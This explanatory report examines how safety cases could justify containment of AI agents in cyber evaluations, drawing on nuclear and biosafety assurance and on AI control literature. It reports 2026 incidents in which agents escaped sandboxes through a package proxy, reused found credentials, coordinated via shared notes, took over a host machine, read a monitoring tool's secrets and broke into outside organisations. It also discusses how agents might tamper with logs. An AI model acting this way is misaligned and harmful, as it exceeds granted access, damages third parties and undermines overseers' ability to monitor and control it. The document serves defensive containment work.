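The result is near 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for evidence that is about as likely whether the claim is true or false, and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose a tester claims that a test environment has no open path to the outside, and cites 1,000 runs in which no model got out. If the claim is true, a clean record is certain. But if a path is open and models use it only once in 10,000 runs, a clean record is still about 90 per cent likely. The measure is then roughly 0.05, so the runs provide almost no support for the claim. Trying to connect out from every machine in the exercise would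 give much stronger evidence, because an attempt would probably succeed if there were a path. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against calculating such figures and prefer judgements of low, medium and high, but it is still useful to ask how much less likely the evidence would be if the claim were false.

A case is "indefeasible" in their sense when its writers know of no credible doubt that would change the conclusion, and have examined every remaining doubt and consciously decided how to treat it. This standard is demanding but doesn't require certainty. To help meet it, they suggest having a separate team write a countercase, an argument that the main claim is false. *Defeater Cards* (2026) adds that the writers should record why they included or dismissed each defeater and what they assumed, so that reviewers can reopen the question if circumstances change. AISI's outdated judgement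 about internet access was one such dismissal.

Turning all this into a single number is harder. If the lower claims are independent and the steps are deductive, confidence in the top claim is the product of confidence in each claim that rests directly on evidence, so a long argument needs very strong support for every such claim. With 20 of them, 95 per cent confidence in each gives about 36 per cent confidence in the top claim, and 99 per cent in each gives about 82 per cent.

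Two critics, Graydon and Holloway, examined 12 earlier methods for calculating confidence and got implausible results from all of them. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their own method applies numbers only after reviewers have found the argument logically sound. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), they concede that the absolute figures for higher-level claims mean little and are useful only for comparison. Their later paper, *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), treats probability as one of four views of confidence, alongside logical soundness, the search for objections and the remaining risks.

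### As low as reasonably practicable

No barrier is perfect, so a safety case also needs a rule for when to stop adding barriers. British law requires operators to reduce a risk unless the money, time and effort needed would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Engineers call this reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test dates from a 1949 case against the National Coal Board, after the death of an employee.

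Regulators divide risks into three regions. Some risks are so great that the operator may not run the system, and others are so small that it need do nothing more. Society tolerates the risks in between only if reducing them further is impracticable or the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This test deliberately favours safety, so a measure may be compulsory even if it costs somewhat more than it saves. HSE recommends that operators start from the industry's good practice and use cost-benefit calculations only to support expert judgement.

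On these terms, an AI tester would find it very hard to justify skipping a check of every outbound connection if the check took an engineer one afternoon. Whether to accept a three-week delay to rebuild the whole environment would need more argument, which the tester would have to make openly. AI testing also has little settled good practice to start from.

The test has critics, who objected when British Rail used a cost-benefit analysis to reject automatic train protection across its network. They argued that such reasoning accepts preventable accidents. Sujan and colleagues think this objection is especially strong when the victims had no part in the activity, like people who live near a chemical works. The organisations that AI models broke into in 2026 also had no part in the activity. They had not agreed to any test, and the benefits of testing went mostly to others.

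### Testing a physical barrier

A reactor's containment building is the last barrier between damaged fuel and the public, and operators test it for leaks. In the United States, Appendix J of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reactor licensing rules describes the tests. For the whole-building test, the operator seals the building, pumps in air to the peak pressure calculated for a major loss of coolant, and measures how much escapes. The plant's licence sets the limit, often around 0.1 per cent of the air per day.

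Operators also test the likely weak points one at a time, checking the seals around hatches, airlocks and cables, and the valves that close off pipes running through the wall. For the whole-building test, operators must close these valves in the normal way, without adjusting or tightening them beforehand, so that the result reflects how the building would perform in an accident. They run this test before the reactor first starts up and then at intervals of up to 15 years for plants with good records. They run the local tests more often, and must test again after a major modification to the containment.

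High-containment biological laboratories, which handle dangerous microbes, rely on airflow as well as walls. Fans keep air moving inwards, and fine filters clean it on the way out. The US government's manual on laboratory biosafety calls for the operator to verify, before work begins and every year afterwards, that the facility performs as designed. Technicians check each filter by releasing a fine aerosol on one side and scanning for it on the other. They also simulate failures, such as a stopped exhaust fan, to confirm that air does not start flowing out of the laboratory. Such simulations are the closest physical equivalent to deliberately switching off a sandbox to check that the outer boundary holds.

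A leak-rate test supports only the claim that the building leaked no more than its licence allows on the day of the test, at the specified pressure. Plants also have interlocks and procedures for the airlock doors, because the test can't show that the doors will be kept closed in future. A small leak from a building releases only a small amount of material, whereas an AI agent that finds an open network connection can usually do whatever the connection permits. Anyone writing a containment case for AI could still use the practice of testing the barrier as it stands, under the worst expected conditions and again after every change. But they would have to explain what a leak rate measures for an AI system before setting an acceptable one.

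### Defence in depth and shared failures

Nuclear engineers put several barriers between a hazard and the public so that no single failure is enough to cause harm. They call this defence in depth. The benefit depends on whether the barriers fail independently of each other.

Suppose two barriers each fail once in every 1,000 demands. If their failures are independent, both fail once in a million demands. But a fire, a power cut or a badly written maintenance instruction can disable both at once. The FDA lists such common-cause failures among the sources of hazard that pump makers should consider.

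The standard beta-factor model is a simple way to account for it. Engineers split each barrier's failures into a fraction, β, that comes from causes it shares with the other barrier, and a remainder that is independent. If Q is the probability that one barrier fails on demand, the probability that both fail is approximately:

βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

With Q at 1 in 1,000 and β at 10 per cent, the shared part is 0.0001 and the independent part is 0.00000081. Both barriers therefore fail together about once in 10,000 demands, 100 times as often as if they were independent, and nearly all of that risk comes from shared causes. In the simplest version of the model, a shared cause defeats every barrier of the same type, so adding a third identical one hardly helps. Lowering β to 1 per cent, by making the two barriers differ in design, location and maintenance, reduces joint failures to about once in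 91,000 demands.

The model's accuracy depends on its value for β, which engineers estimate from operating records or from checklists that score how different the barriers are. Nobody has comparable records for AI test environments. The OpenAI incident illustrates a high β, because agents could get around both the sandbox and the outbound controls through the package proxy. On that route, the two layers gave little more protection than the proxy did by itself.

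Safety cases have the same problem when they combine confidence in separate claims. Multiplying the confidence levels assumes that the claims are independent, but two claims may rely on the same configuration file or the same engineer's statement. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* therefore uses different calculations depending on how independent the claims are.

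### When the threat searches for weaknesses

Like a safety case, a security assurance case uses claims, arguments and evidence to justify a system's properties, in this case its security. But a security case has to hold up against an attacker who is trying to make its main claim false, for example by searching for an input that will break a program, whereas a mechanical fault such as a stuck valve involves no such search.

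Deliberate attacks undermine the use of failure rates. A single random guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening a four-digit combination lock, but a thief who spends an afternoon trying every combination will certainly open it. The statistical testing in Bloomfield and Rushby's example has the same limitation, since it estimates how often software will fail when the tests resemble the demands of normal use. An attacker picks the rare demand that makes the software fail and repeats it.

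An attacker may also use what they gain from breaking one barrier to get through the next, even if the barriers would fail separately by chance. OpenAI's agents did this with credentials and with notes they left for each other. The "1 in 1,000" for each barrier then has no clear meaning, and neither does β. The safety case has to specify the attacker that the barriers should withstand, including their skill, time and starting access. When the attacker is an AI model, the evaluation is often meant to measure that skill.

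Evidence about security can also go out of date without any change to the system. Equipment wears out gradually, and inspectors can look for the signs, but a proxy with a hidden flaw works normally until someone finds the flaw. After that, anyone who knows about the flaw can get past the proxy. A security case therefore needs a plan for newly discovered weaknesses and an outer boundary that does not depend on the same software.

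Bloomfield and Rushby compare an attacker to a team writing a countercase. The team needs only one strong defeater and the attacker only one vulnerability, while the defender has to deal with all of them. Bloomfield and Rushby think safety cases have served traditional industries well, but report seeing them struggle in security-focused applications. They recommend greater rigour about what the case has left out.

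### Nimrod and the case against safety cases

In 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft was lost over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the independent review, reported in 2009 that it had missed the key dangers. He found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. Haddon-Cave (2017) later told the nuclear industry that the loss was an accident waiting to happen, caused by seven factors that had built up over thirty years.

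The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) reproduces for its inspectors a list of common faults in safety cases from Charles Haddon-Cave's review of the Nimrod aircraft crash. Safety cases were too long and too hard to read, and they gave trivial hazards the same attention as catastrophic ones. Organisations outsourced them to consultants who might never have seen the aircraft. Operators at the Nimrod's home base did not know that the original safety case existed, and only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton, gave full access to it.

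Haddon-Cave also endorsed a list of seven traps by Tim Kelly of the University of York. One is the "apologetic" case, which explains away a known problem to avoid a redesign. Kelly, who had himself helped to develop GSN, also listed the false confidence that people get from elaborate diagrams.

Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces to keep safety cases but make them shorter, have people who knew the aircraft write them, and call them "risk cases". Habli and colleagues also defend safety cases, arguing that their value lies in a way of thinking about safety, and that the approach becomes mere paperwork when organisations adopt the document without that thinking. Their argument is plausible but hard to test, because a defender can always blame a failed case on the wrong attitude.

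In 2011, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised the more basic objection that people who set out to show a system is safe will tend to notice supporting evidence and overlook contrary evidence. On this view, confirmation bias comes from the task itself and affects even careful writers. Leveson would have engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe. Haddon-Cave had made a similar complaint about safety cases written to prove an aircraft safe without considering why it might not be.

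Assurance 2.0 partly addresses this by using countercases and recorded defeaters, which require somebody to argue the other side while the design can still change. Outside reviewers also help, though Bloomfield and Rushby observe that they usually arrive late. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) used Assurance 2.0 to find substantive new concerns in DeepMind's published argument. This is a good sign for the method, but it also supports Leveson's diagnosis, because DeepMind had not dealt with those concerns itself.

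The evidence that safety cases reduce accidents is thin. Sujan and colleagues found that industries had adopted them because writing the reasoning down seemed obviously better than leaving it implicit. A 2006 review of Britain's rules for major onshore hazards found no direct evidence that the rules had reduced the risk of accidents. Train accidents fell after the railways adopted safety cases, but they were already falling. Aircraft certification, unlike that of air traffic systems, does not require safety cases, and civil aviation has an extremely low accident rate.

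However, a 2010 study of the oil and gas industry in Australia and New Zealand found that people in the industry still considered safety cases the most effective approach, despite flaws in how companies used them. This finding reflects professional opinion and is little evidence of an effect on accident rates. Major accidents are so rare that a real improvement could take decades to show up in the figures, so the lack of proof that safety cases reduce accidents is only weak evidence against them.

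Sujan and colleagues asked whether hospitals should adopt safety cases. Hospital safety management was less mature than that of the older industries, and they recommended that hospitals use safety cases mainly to set out the risks, not to prove to a regulator that the risks were acceptable. AI testing is at a similar stage. Several developers learned only in 2026 that test machines they had thought were offline were connected to the internet.

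## What would an AI containment case have to claim?

As of early December 2026, no AI developer or evaluator appears to have published a full containment case for a test environment. Researchers have published outlines of safety cases for AI models since 2024, but mainly to help developers decide whether to release a model. Two papers from 2026 address test environments directly, though neither works through a case for a real cyber evaluation. Together, the outlines and the two papers cover much of what a containment case would have to claim.

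### Four kinds of argument

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts safety arguments into four types and illustrates them with reasons why a robber will not steal a diamond. An inability argument is that the robber is an infant, a control argument is that the robber is in jail, and a trustworthiness argument is that this robber does not steal. A deference argument is that a trusted adviser, the head of the security service, says the diamond is safe. For an AI system, that adviser would be another AI.

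A containment case would have to rest mainly on control, the claim that the model cannot cause harm given the restrictions on it. A cyber evaluation can't take for granted that the model would be unable to cause harm without those restrictions, and containment shouldn't depend on the model being trustworthy. Deferring to AI advisers is also a weak basis, since Clymer and colleagues thought in 2024 that such advisers were far from credible enough.

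Isolation is the version of this argument closest to containment. The developer sandboxes the system so that it can interact with the world only through a few well-monitored channels. A package proxy is one such channel, so an isolation argument has to cover everything the proxy can do.

To make a control argument, the developer must first secure the model's weights, because a thief could run a copy without the restrictions. The developer then assumes that the model will pursue its best strategy for causing harm. A red team, playing the attacker, lists strategies for evading the restrictions and devises a safe stand-in task for each. If the model fails these tasks even after training on worked examples, the developer has some reason to think it would also fail at the real strategies.

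The red team has to be about as good as the model at inventing strategies, because it can't test for a strategy it hasn't thought of. People have some advantages, since they know how the defences work, can refine an attack over many attempts and can use AI tools. Clymer and colleagues doubt that this will be enough for systems whose work people can no longer reliably check, which might devise an escape plan the red team would never consider.

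In the last step of their procedure for building a whole case, after assessing each part of a system separately, the developer looks for harm that several parts could cause together. This step matters for containment because a reviewer who considered OpenAI's runs one at a time might have missed the message board that connected them.

### From top claim to test score

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that AISI made safety cases one of its research agendas in 2024. AISI researchers have since published partial cases, called sketches and templates, that build on Clymer and colleagues' categories. One sketch concerns AI control, in which developers use monitoring and other restrictions to prevent harm from a model they may not be able to trust.

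Four AISI researchers also helped to write a safety case template about hacking ability (*Safety case template for frontier AI*, 2024), which Goemans, Buhl and colleagues describe as a proof of concept. It is for a model about to be released, and most of it concerns people who might use the model to attack others, so it is not a containment case. But it shows in detail how a writer could connect a broad claim about cyber risk to a test score.

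| Level | Claim | Support | A defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber risk | The released system poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Separate claims about familiar and novel attacks | New kinds of harm may come faster than the developer can respond |
| Risk model | The system cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure | Research on attackers and advice from experts | Governments keep some attack methods secret |
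| Stand-in tasks | The system stays below the apprentice's level on two sets of capture-the-flag exercises | Experiments with people of known skill, and expert judgement | Evaluators may choose tasks that the system does badly |
| Result | The system scored no higher than the apprentice in a given test set-up | Test scores and independent review | The test may have underestimated the system |
| Full effort | The testers drew out the system's ability as far as the risk model requires | Extra training, better tools, and review of transcripts | Attackers may have better training data or techniques |

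A risk model here is a combination of attacker, method and target. Goemans and colleagues advise developers to start with those that need the least skill from the AI system. If the system can't help a beginner with a basic attack, it is unlikely to help anyone with a harder one.

The score at the bottom of the argument means little unless testers also know how a non-expert and an apprentice would do on the same exercises using only an internet search. Goemans and colleagues prefer to find this out by experiment, but they acknowledge that volunteers may not share real attackers' motivation or practical constraints, so the human baseline the argument depends on is hard to measure.

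Each step down the table also needs a side claim that nothing is missing. Goemans and colleagues leave some of these claims as assumptions. One is that a test can underestimate a system only because the testers did not try hard enough or because the system deliberately did badly. The template makes such assumptions easy for a reviewer to find, but the writer of a safety case would still have to defend them.

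### Where inability arguments run out

Testers can list familiar kinds of attack and check whether a model can carry them out, but they can't do this for attacks unlike any seen before. Goemans and colleagues instead rely on three kinds of evidence: that the developer watches for new threats, that it will revise the safety case when it finds one, and that it can quickly take the system offline. This evidence supports a claim that the developer would notice and respond, but it doesn't show that the model is incapable of a novel attack. The developer may also notice too late. OpenAI's agents were back on the internet 11 days before the company's monitoring flagged related attacks.

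An unknown software flaw creates the same difficulty, even when the type of attack is familiar. An inability argument for containment would have to show that the model cannot find a way through this sandbox and the services connected to it. The model's failure on a set of exercises supports that conclusion only if the flaws in the exercises are at least as easy to find as those in the sandbox, and nobody can compare them while the sandbox's flaws are unknown.

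Clymer and colleagues suggest allowing a margin of safety by showing that a model fails even at much easier versions of the dangerous task. This works for a weak model. In March 2024 they could write that evaluations strongly suggested AI systems were unable to escape to an unmonitored server. The margin was gone by the summer of 2026, when models had solved 700 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym at least once and two of OpenAI's agents had taken full control of the virtual machine that hosted their sandbox.

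Clymer and colleagues rated inability arguments as practical and potentially strong but poorly suited to more capable systems, because a system that could do half of all cognitive work, by economic value, would probably have some dangerous abilities too. Buhl and colleagues also expected developers to need other arguments eventually. They warned that nobody had tested these arguments in the real world, and that the stakes would be higher by the time developers depended on them.

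### A test environment in eight parts

If the model's weakness can't support the case, the test environment has to. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, offer a way to describe one. The three researchers, from Fujitsu Research of Europe, use "AI sandbox" for the whole experiment around a system, including the monitoring and the records, and not just for the isolated computer. They write it as a list of eight parts:

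S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R)

Their example is a warehouse robot on a test stand, with a gripper that handles a real load and a relay that activates if the gripper presses too hard. The table applies the same parts to a cyber evaluation like OpenAI's.

| Symbol | Part | In a cyber evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| U | System under test | The model and its scaffolding |
| E | Environment | The machines the model should attack |
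| B | Boundary | Containers, outbound network controls and the package proxy |
| C | Conditions the testers can vary | Tasks, instructions, tools and time limits |
| M | Measurement | Transcripts and network logs |
| I | Means of intervention | Stopping runs and revoking credentials |
| A | Preserved records | Configurations, transcripts and results |
| R | Residual risk | Undiscovered flaws in the proxy, for example |

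The package proxy is part of the containment boundary, but it could also go under E because agents use it to do their work. Singh and colleagues warn of a similar problem with digital twins, which are computer models linked to real equipment. A two-way link may let engineers observe a factory accurately, but it may also let an injected command reach the machinery.

They then fix the form that a claim should take. In a particular sandbox, under stated assumptions, interventions and measurements, the system showed a certain property in the tests that actually ran. Those tests are only part of what C allows, so the claim has to name them. Any conclusion about use elsewhere depends on six kinds of assumption, which concern:

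- how realistic the environment is
- which events the tests covered
- what the monitors could see
- how far the set-up could limit harm
- whether the results carry over to the real setting
- who reviews the records and how they affect the decision

Containment is the fourth assumption on this list. Singh and colleagues treat it as something testers need to run an informative experiment safely. A containment case would make it the main claim, but the other five assumptions would still matter. For instance, if the monitors can't see traffic from the target machines, a log showing no outside connections is poor evidence that there were none.

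### The weakest necessary evidence

Singh and colleagues grade evidence on fifteen dimensions, of which containment is one. The grades are Strong, Moderate, Weak and Absent, with Unclear for cases where the public evidence is too thin to judge. A Strong grade for containment requires a boundary and a means of intervention that someone has tested. They then limit each claim to the grade of its weakest necessary support:

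L(D) = min e(d), taken over every d in Rel(D)

Here D is the claim, Rel(D) is the set of dimensions whose failure would by itself defeat the claim, and e(d) is the grade for dimension d. A grade of Unclear counts as Absent. The result improves only if the weakest dimension improves, and if two tie for weakest, both have to improve.

Suppose a tester has Strong evidence that agents cannot break out of a virtual machine and that the logs are complete, but nobody has checked whether the machine can reach the internet. The network is graded Unclear, which is treated as Absent, so the whole claim that the model cannot reach the outside is also graded Absent. Anthropic and Irregular were in roughly this position, and a better virtual machine would not have helped them.

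One of the four worked examples in *AI Sandboxes* concerns an agent that uses software tools. Researchers can test such agents in WebArena, a set of self-hosted web applications, or in ToolSandbox, which provides simulated tools that keep track of what the agent has done. Singh and colleagues consider a developer who sees high success rates there and concludes that the agent would be safe with people's real accounts. If the logs are complete and the tests repeatable, the evidence earns Strong grades for observability and reproducibility. If the tests left out irreversible actions and hidden instructions planted in web pages, the evidence on those points is Weak. There is no evidence that permission checks would limit what the agent could do with a real account, so the grade for the claim is Absent.

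Running more tasks would not raise that grade. The developer would have to test the permission checks, or make only the narrower claim that the agent completed certain tasks with the simulated tools. The example is hypothetical, and the grades are its authors' judgements about a described set-up. But it fits what happened in 2026, when several agents left environments full of fictional targets and then used real credentials they had found. The testers had not examined what those credentials allowed.

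The rule has two limits that matter for a containment case. It can't expose a dimension that nobody thought to include, such as whether a fictional company shares its name with a real domain. Singh and colleagues treat such an omission as a flaw in the argument, which a separate review of the argument's scope must catch. The rule also doesn't account for small doubts adding up over a long argument, since twenty claims with Strong support still combine to a Strong grade. Singh and colleagues accept that the rule doesn't give a probability of safety and that Strong grades throughout don't prove a claim.

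They also consider tampering with the records, whether by a person or by the system under test. An agent that could edit its logs might make weak evidence look strong without leaving the sandbox. To mislead a reviewer who follows the rule, it would have to hide every one of the weakest points, because making an already stronger dimension look better would change nothing. OpenAI's agents read secrets belonging to the company's security monitoring tool, so a containment case would need to claim that the agent cannot alter the evidence about itself.

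### A boundary outside the sandbox

Some evaluations test whether an agent can escape from its sandbox, so their safety cases cannot reasonably claim that the agent will stay inside. Lu therefore proposes "nested containment", in which the sandbox sits within an outer boundary enforced by separate controls. To show that the public is protected, the safety case must then claim that the outer boundary will hold even if the sandbox fails or the testers have relaxed controls inside it.

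The monitoring, network controls and stored evidence sit between the two boundaries, out of the agent's reach. Testers can also put a simulated outside system there. An agent that gets out of its sandbox then finds what looks like another organisation's server, and the testers can watch what it does without anyone being harmed. They may let the run continue within limits agreed beforehand, but must stop it if the agent reaches one of those limits, threatens the outer boundary or can no longer be monitored properly.

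Lu applies the same restrictions to agents that help run an evaluation by preparing tasks or reviewing results. These agents may also behave unsafely, and calling them "assistants" is no reason to let them change the outer controls.

Lu argues that an ordinary control can hold back a very capable agent because checking a simple condition is often easier than solving the agent's task. A network rule can block every connection to the public internet even if no one understands the agent's plan. Lu notes that not every safety condition is this simple. Checking that an agent makes "no harmful request to the package proxy", for example, requires someone to know which requests are harmful.

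OpenAI's experience shows how much the wording of the claim matters. Its outbound network controls worked as an outer boundary should, but agents could bypass them through the proxy. A useful claim would have been that every route to the outside, including those open to permitted services, passes through the outer boundary. Lu reports no trial of nested containment and does not say how agents behind the outer boundary would get the outside software they often need.

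The idea of surrounding an AI system with several barriers predates the agents that now make it necessary. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) proposed layers of dissimilar mechanisms, arranged so that an AI could attack an outer layer only after defeating all the layers inside it. Every major virtualisation and sandboxing product they checked had had critical flaws discovered within the previous two years, so they wanted a design that would still contain the AI if any single component had a flaw. They also suggested research on fake escape routes with alarms, which resemble Lu's simulated outside system.

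Babcock and colleagues worried about a future artificial general intelligence that would want to preserve itself and gain resources. Lu's argument requires only an agent that keeps trying to complete its task. Babcock and colleagues also assumed that a laboratory could simply disconnect its machines from the internet, but they thought this insufficient because it does not protect the monitoring or the hardware from tampering. In 2026, several test environments were not even fully disconnected.

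They sorted containment by what it would cost the researchers:

| Level | Cost to the research | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Little; simple and convenient to use | Virtual machines, firewalls, software sandboxes |
| Medium | Noticeable, but within the same order of magnitude | Independent supervision in real time; preventing the AI from building up information about its researchers between runs |
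| Heavy | Very high | Answering only a few yes-or-no questions; running the AI as an encrypted computation |

On this scale, the containers and network controls at OpenAI were light containment. Babcock and colleagues thought light measures suited groups that did not yet have a general AI, and predicted that competition would keep researchers from using heavy ones. They also feared that researchers would break something essential to security to get around an inconvenient restriction. They tested nothing and had a different kind of AI in mind, so their paper is now mostly of historical interest, but they had already identified the conflict between secure containment and convenient research.

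### What the claim covers, and when it expires

Buhl and colleagues argue that the scope of a safety case should describe the system and its setting in detail, state any time limit and assumptions, and specify which changes the case allows and which require a new one. Their example of a time limit for a released system is two years. The incidents of 2026 show, for each part of the scope, that a containment claim may need to expire much sooner.

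| Part of the scope | What the claim should specify | What went wrong in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The version, its scaffolding, and which safeguards are off | AISI kept relying on a judgement about internet access that it had made for earlier models |
| Tools and targets | Every machine the agent can use or break into | At Irregular, some agents reached the internet through the machines they were attacking |
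| Permitted services | What each service can reach, and who else uses it | Separate runs at OpenAI shared one credential for the package proxy |
| Partner | Which company sets and checks each part of the configuration | Anthropic and Irregular both wrongly believed that the test machines were offline |
| Dates | When someone last checked facts that can change | Irregular's name check missed a real domain, and people can register new ones at any time |

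A narrow claim is easier to support, but it can be too narrow to protect anyone. For example, "The agent's container has no direct connection to the internet" was true at OpenAI throughout. The incidents suggest that a containment case should make the broader claim that no machine, credential or service the agent can use or take over lets it affect anything outside the test. AISI's tests could not have met this claim because they deliberately allowed internet access.

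Some changes should void the claim immediately. A new round of training may give a model abilities that the argument did not cover. A rebuilt proxy is a different service, even if engineers rebuilt it to make it safer, as OpenAI did on 6 July. Adding a tool, a credential or a second group of agents can open a route that did not exist during the earlier check. Lu would have testers recheck a control whenever a change to the environment could affect it.

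Other changes happen outside the test environment, where the tester may not notice them. Somebody may publish a flaw in the proxy software or register the fictional company's name. Buhl and colleagues recommend regular reviews and deciding in advance which events should trigger an update to the safety case. For released systems, Clymer and colleagues want outside auditors to keep checking whether the case still holds, and to revoke approval if it does not. A tester could also treat the start of each series of runs as a trigger for an update, but developers often ask Irregular for thousands of simulations within 72 hours, which would leave little time for a review.

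Starting again for each evaluation would take a lot of work. Lu suggests that teams which share an evaluation environment could reuse evidence about its controls and test only what differs in their own evaluation. But nobody has yet worked out which findings they can safely reuse. Sharing can also spread a mistake, as it did when one missed domain name in Irregular's shared scenario affected several developers.

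### What safety engineers object to

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but have adopted too little of the method. Their main complaint is that AI researchers, in their sketches of safety cases, mostly start with a finished model and ask whether it is safe to deploy. Engineers in other industries begin a safety case when they begin the design, and maintain it until the system goes out of use. They give the example of aviation, where an aircraft is safe because of the decisions engineers made throughout its development, not merely because it did not crash in testing.

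Their complaint is even more serious for containment. OpenAI never planned to release the research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in, so a safety case written for a release decision would never have covered it. Clymer and colleagues count some testing as internal deployment, such as moving a model to a less secure environment, but they do not develop the point in their main argument.

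Feakins and colleagues also criticise the cyber template's claim about novel attacks, which rests directly on three pieces of evidence with no argument to explain why they are enough. The missing explanation matters because this is where the template moves from "the model cannot do this" to "we would notice if it did". A writer who had to supply the explanation would have had to defend that move.

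One of their weaker objections is to Clymer and colleagues' proposal that outside experts write a "risk case", arguing that the system is dangerous, for regulators to read alongside the safety case. They point out that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. Neither fact shows that a second, opposing document would be useless. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend something very similar, which they call a countercase.

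A containment case would have to combine a safety case with a security case, because the system under test may itself be the attacker. The two have historically been separate fields, so the containment case should explain why it merges them.

The AI researchers had answered part of this criticism before Feakins and colleagues published it. Buhl and colleagues described the safety case as a living document that developers should start during design, so that safety is built in from the beginning. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge the passage but find it brief. Goemans and colleagues had also said that a case covering every risk over a system's whole life did not seem feasible in 2024, and that methods from other industries would not necessarily transfer well.

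Feakins and colleagues reply that if none of the methods transfer, the success of safety cases elsewhere is no reason to use them for AI. They accept that many of the quantitative methods will be hard to apply to such unpredictable systems. They most want to carry over the practice of identifying hazards early, reducing each one, and recording who accepted the remaining risk. For a cyber evaluation, someone would have to sign off on the risk that a model breaks into a third party's computer.

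Another objection comes from within AI safety: Greenblatt, whom Feakins and colleagues cite, argues that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risks throughout development. In their view, Greenblatt's criticism describes "paper safety", where an organisation writes the document to approve a decision it has already made.

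Feakins and colleagues drew up an example of the kind of safety case they would prefer, using Goal Structuring Notation, with controls for each hazard during development, at deployment and afterwards. The two hazards it covers are a model that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and a model that pretends to share its developers' aims. It does not cover a model that gets out of its test environment.

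## What evidence shows that the configuration and access controls hold?

Since August 2026, developers and evaluators have published a lot about which controls they now use but very little about how well those controls work. A description of a firewall is only a claim, which has to be supported by a record, such as a log of attempted connections, and an explanation of what the record proves. Some records prove almost nothing, such as the written statement Anthropic and Irregular had that their test machines were offline.

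### A setting, a sentence in a prompt and a network trace

A tester who claims that a sandbox cannot reach the internet might cite a configuration file, which contains the rule that engineers want the network to apply. They might also cite the prompt, if it includes a statement that the model has no internet access, or a network trace, which is a record of the connections that machines attempted and the outcome of each.

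The sentence in the prompt is the weakest evidence of the three, because it records only what its writer believed. The configuration file is stronger because the network equipment reads it, but the file may belong to a different machine, a later command may have overridden it, or traffic may take a route that the rule does not cover. A trace comes from the network in use, so it can expose a mistake in the prompt or the configuration file.

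Lu proposes an "independent verifier" to turn such a trace into evidence. Suppose a network control is meant to block connections from the sandbox to the public internet. The testers attempt a connection, a mechanism separate from the control records the traffic, and the verifier checks the recording to determine whether the control blocked the attempt. Neither the agents nor the control may alter the recording or the criteria for passing. The system stores the tested configuration with the trace and the finding, so a person can later check whether the environment in use still matches the one that passed.

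A trace that shows no outside connections is weak evidence that the controls hold unless someone tried to make one. Testers need to try from every machine an agent can use or take over, including its targets. They also need to know that each test connection would have succeeded if the path had been open, because an attempt can also fail for other reasons, such as the machine being switched off.

Even a blocked attempt shows only that the controls stopped that attempt. The timeline in OpenAI's technical report lists three requests that agents sent to outside addresses through the rebuilt package proxy at about midday on 6 July. All three returned errors, which a reviewer that afternoon could reasonably have taken as a sign that the repair had worked. About 35 hours later, agents reached the internet through the same proxy. The test's safety depended on the proxy blocking every such request,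 in any form, and three errors were not enough to show that it would.

### How AISI matches isolation to risk

The records a tester needs depend on the kinds of isolation the test relies on. The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit includes a protocol for choosing these, which considers tools, the host computer and the network separately. For example, a team could let a model run any code but give it no network access. AISI says it built the toolkit because existing sandboxes tied these choices together, such as by running Python code securely but cutting off the internet and the file system.

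The toolkit has three plugins. One uses Docker Compose, which sets up several linked containers and is the easiest to start with. Another uses Kubernetes, which can imitate more complicated environments and starts or stops containers as demand changes. The third uses Proxmox to run virtual machines for high-risk evaluations. The more capable the model or the higher the stakes of the test, the more secure the sandbox should be. AISI intends the senior person responsible for an evaluation to settle the details case by case with the technical lead. It has also helped the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the independent evaluators METR and Apollo Research adopt the toolkit's open-source sandboxes.

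The protocol is sensible, but it works only if the people using it judge the risk correctly on every axis. In AISI's July incident, the host was well protected but the network was not, even though AISI was already using fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. The tests of hacking ability therefore had the loosest network controls, and AISI had also turned off the developers' filters for those tests.

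None of those agents tried to break out. This is mildly encouraging about the agents, but it is no evidence about whether the virtual machines would hold, because nobody attacked them.

### Six controls and what their records leave open

| Control | What it prevents | Record that would support it | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound traffic blocked by default | Use of a connection left open by mistake | Failed test connections from every machine in the exercise | Routes and types of traffic that nobody tried |
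| Limits on permitted services | A service passing an agent's request to the outside | A trace of the service's own outbound connections | Undiscovered flaws in the service |
| Credentials kept outside the sandbox | An agent using the tester's own keys | A search of the sandbox for keys, and a trial revocation | Keys that the agent finds somewhere else |
| Separation from production | An agent moving from the test into the tester's live systems | A list of shared links and accounts, with failed attempts to use them | Other organisations' live systems |
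| Virtual-machine isolation | An agent taking over the underlying computer | Software versions, settings and break-out tests | Undiscovered flaws in the virtual machine |
| Protected boundary settings | An agent, or a service it controls, loosening the rules | Failed attempts to change the rules from inside | Mistakes by people who may change them |

Blocking outbound traffic by default is valuable mostly because a forgotten rule then stops something the agent needs, and somebody soon complains. If a network allows traffic by default, a forgotten rule leaves a path open and the test runs as normal, so nobody has a reason to look. Anthropic's own computing clusters already blocked outbound traffic by default, but the machines at Irregular were not part of them, so the clusters' record can't support a claim about those machines.

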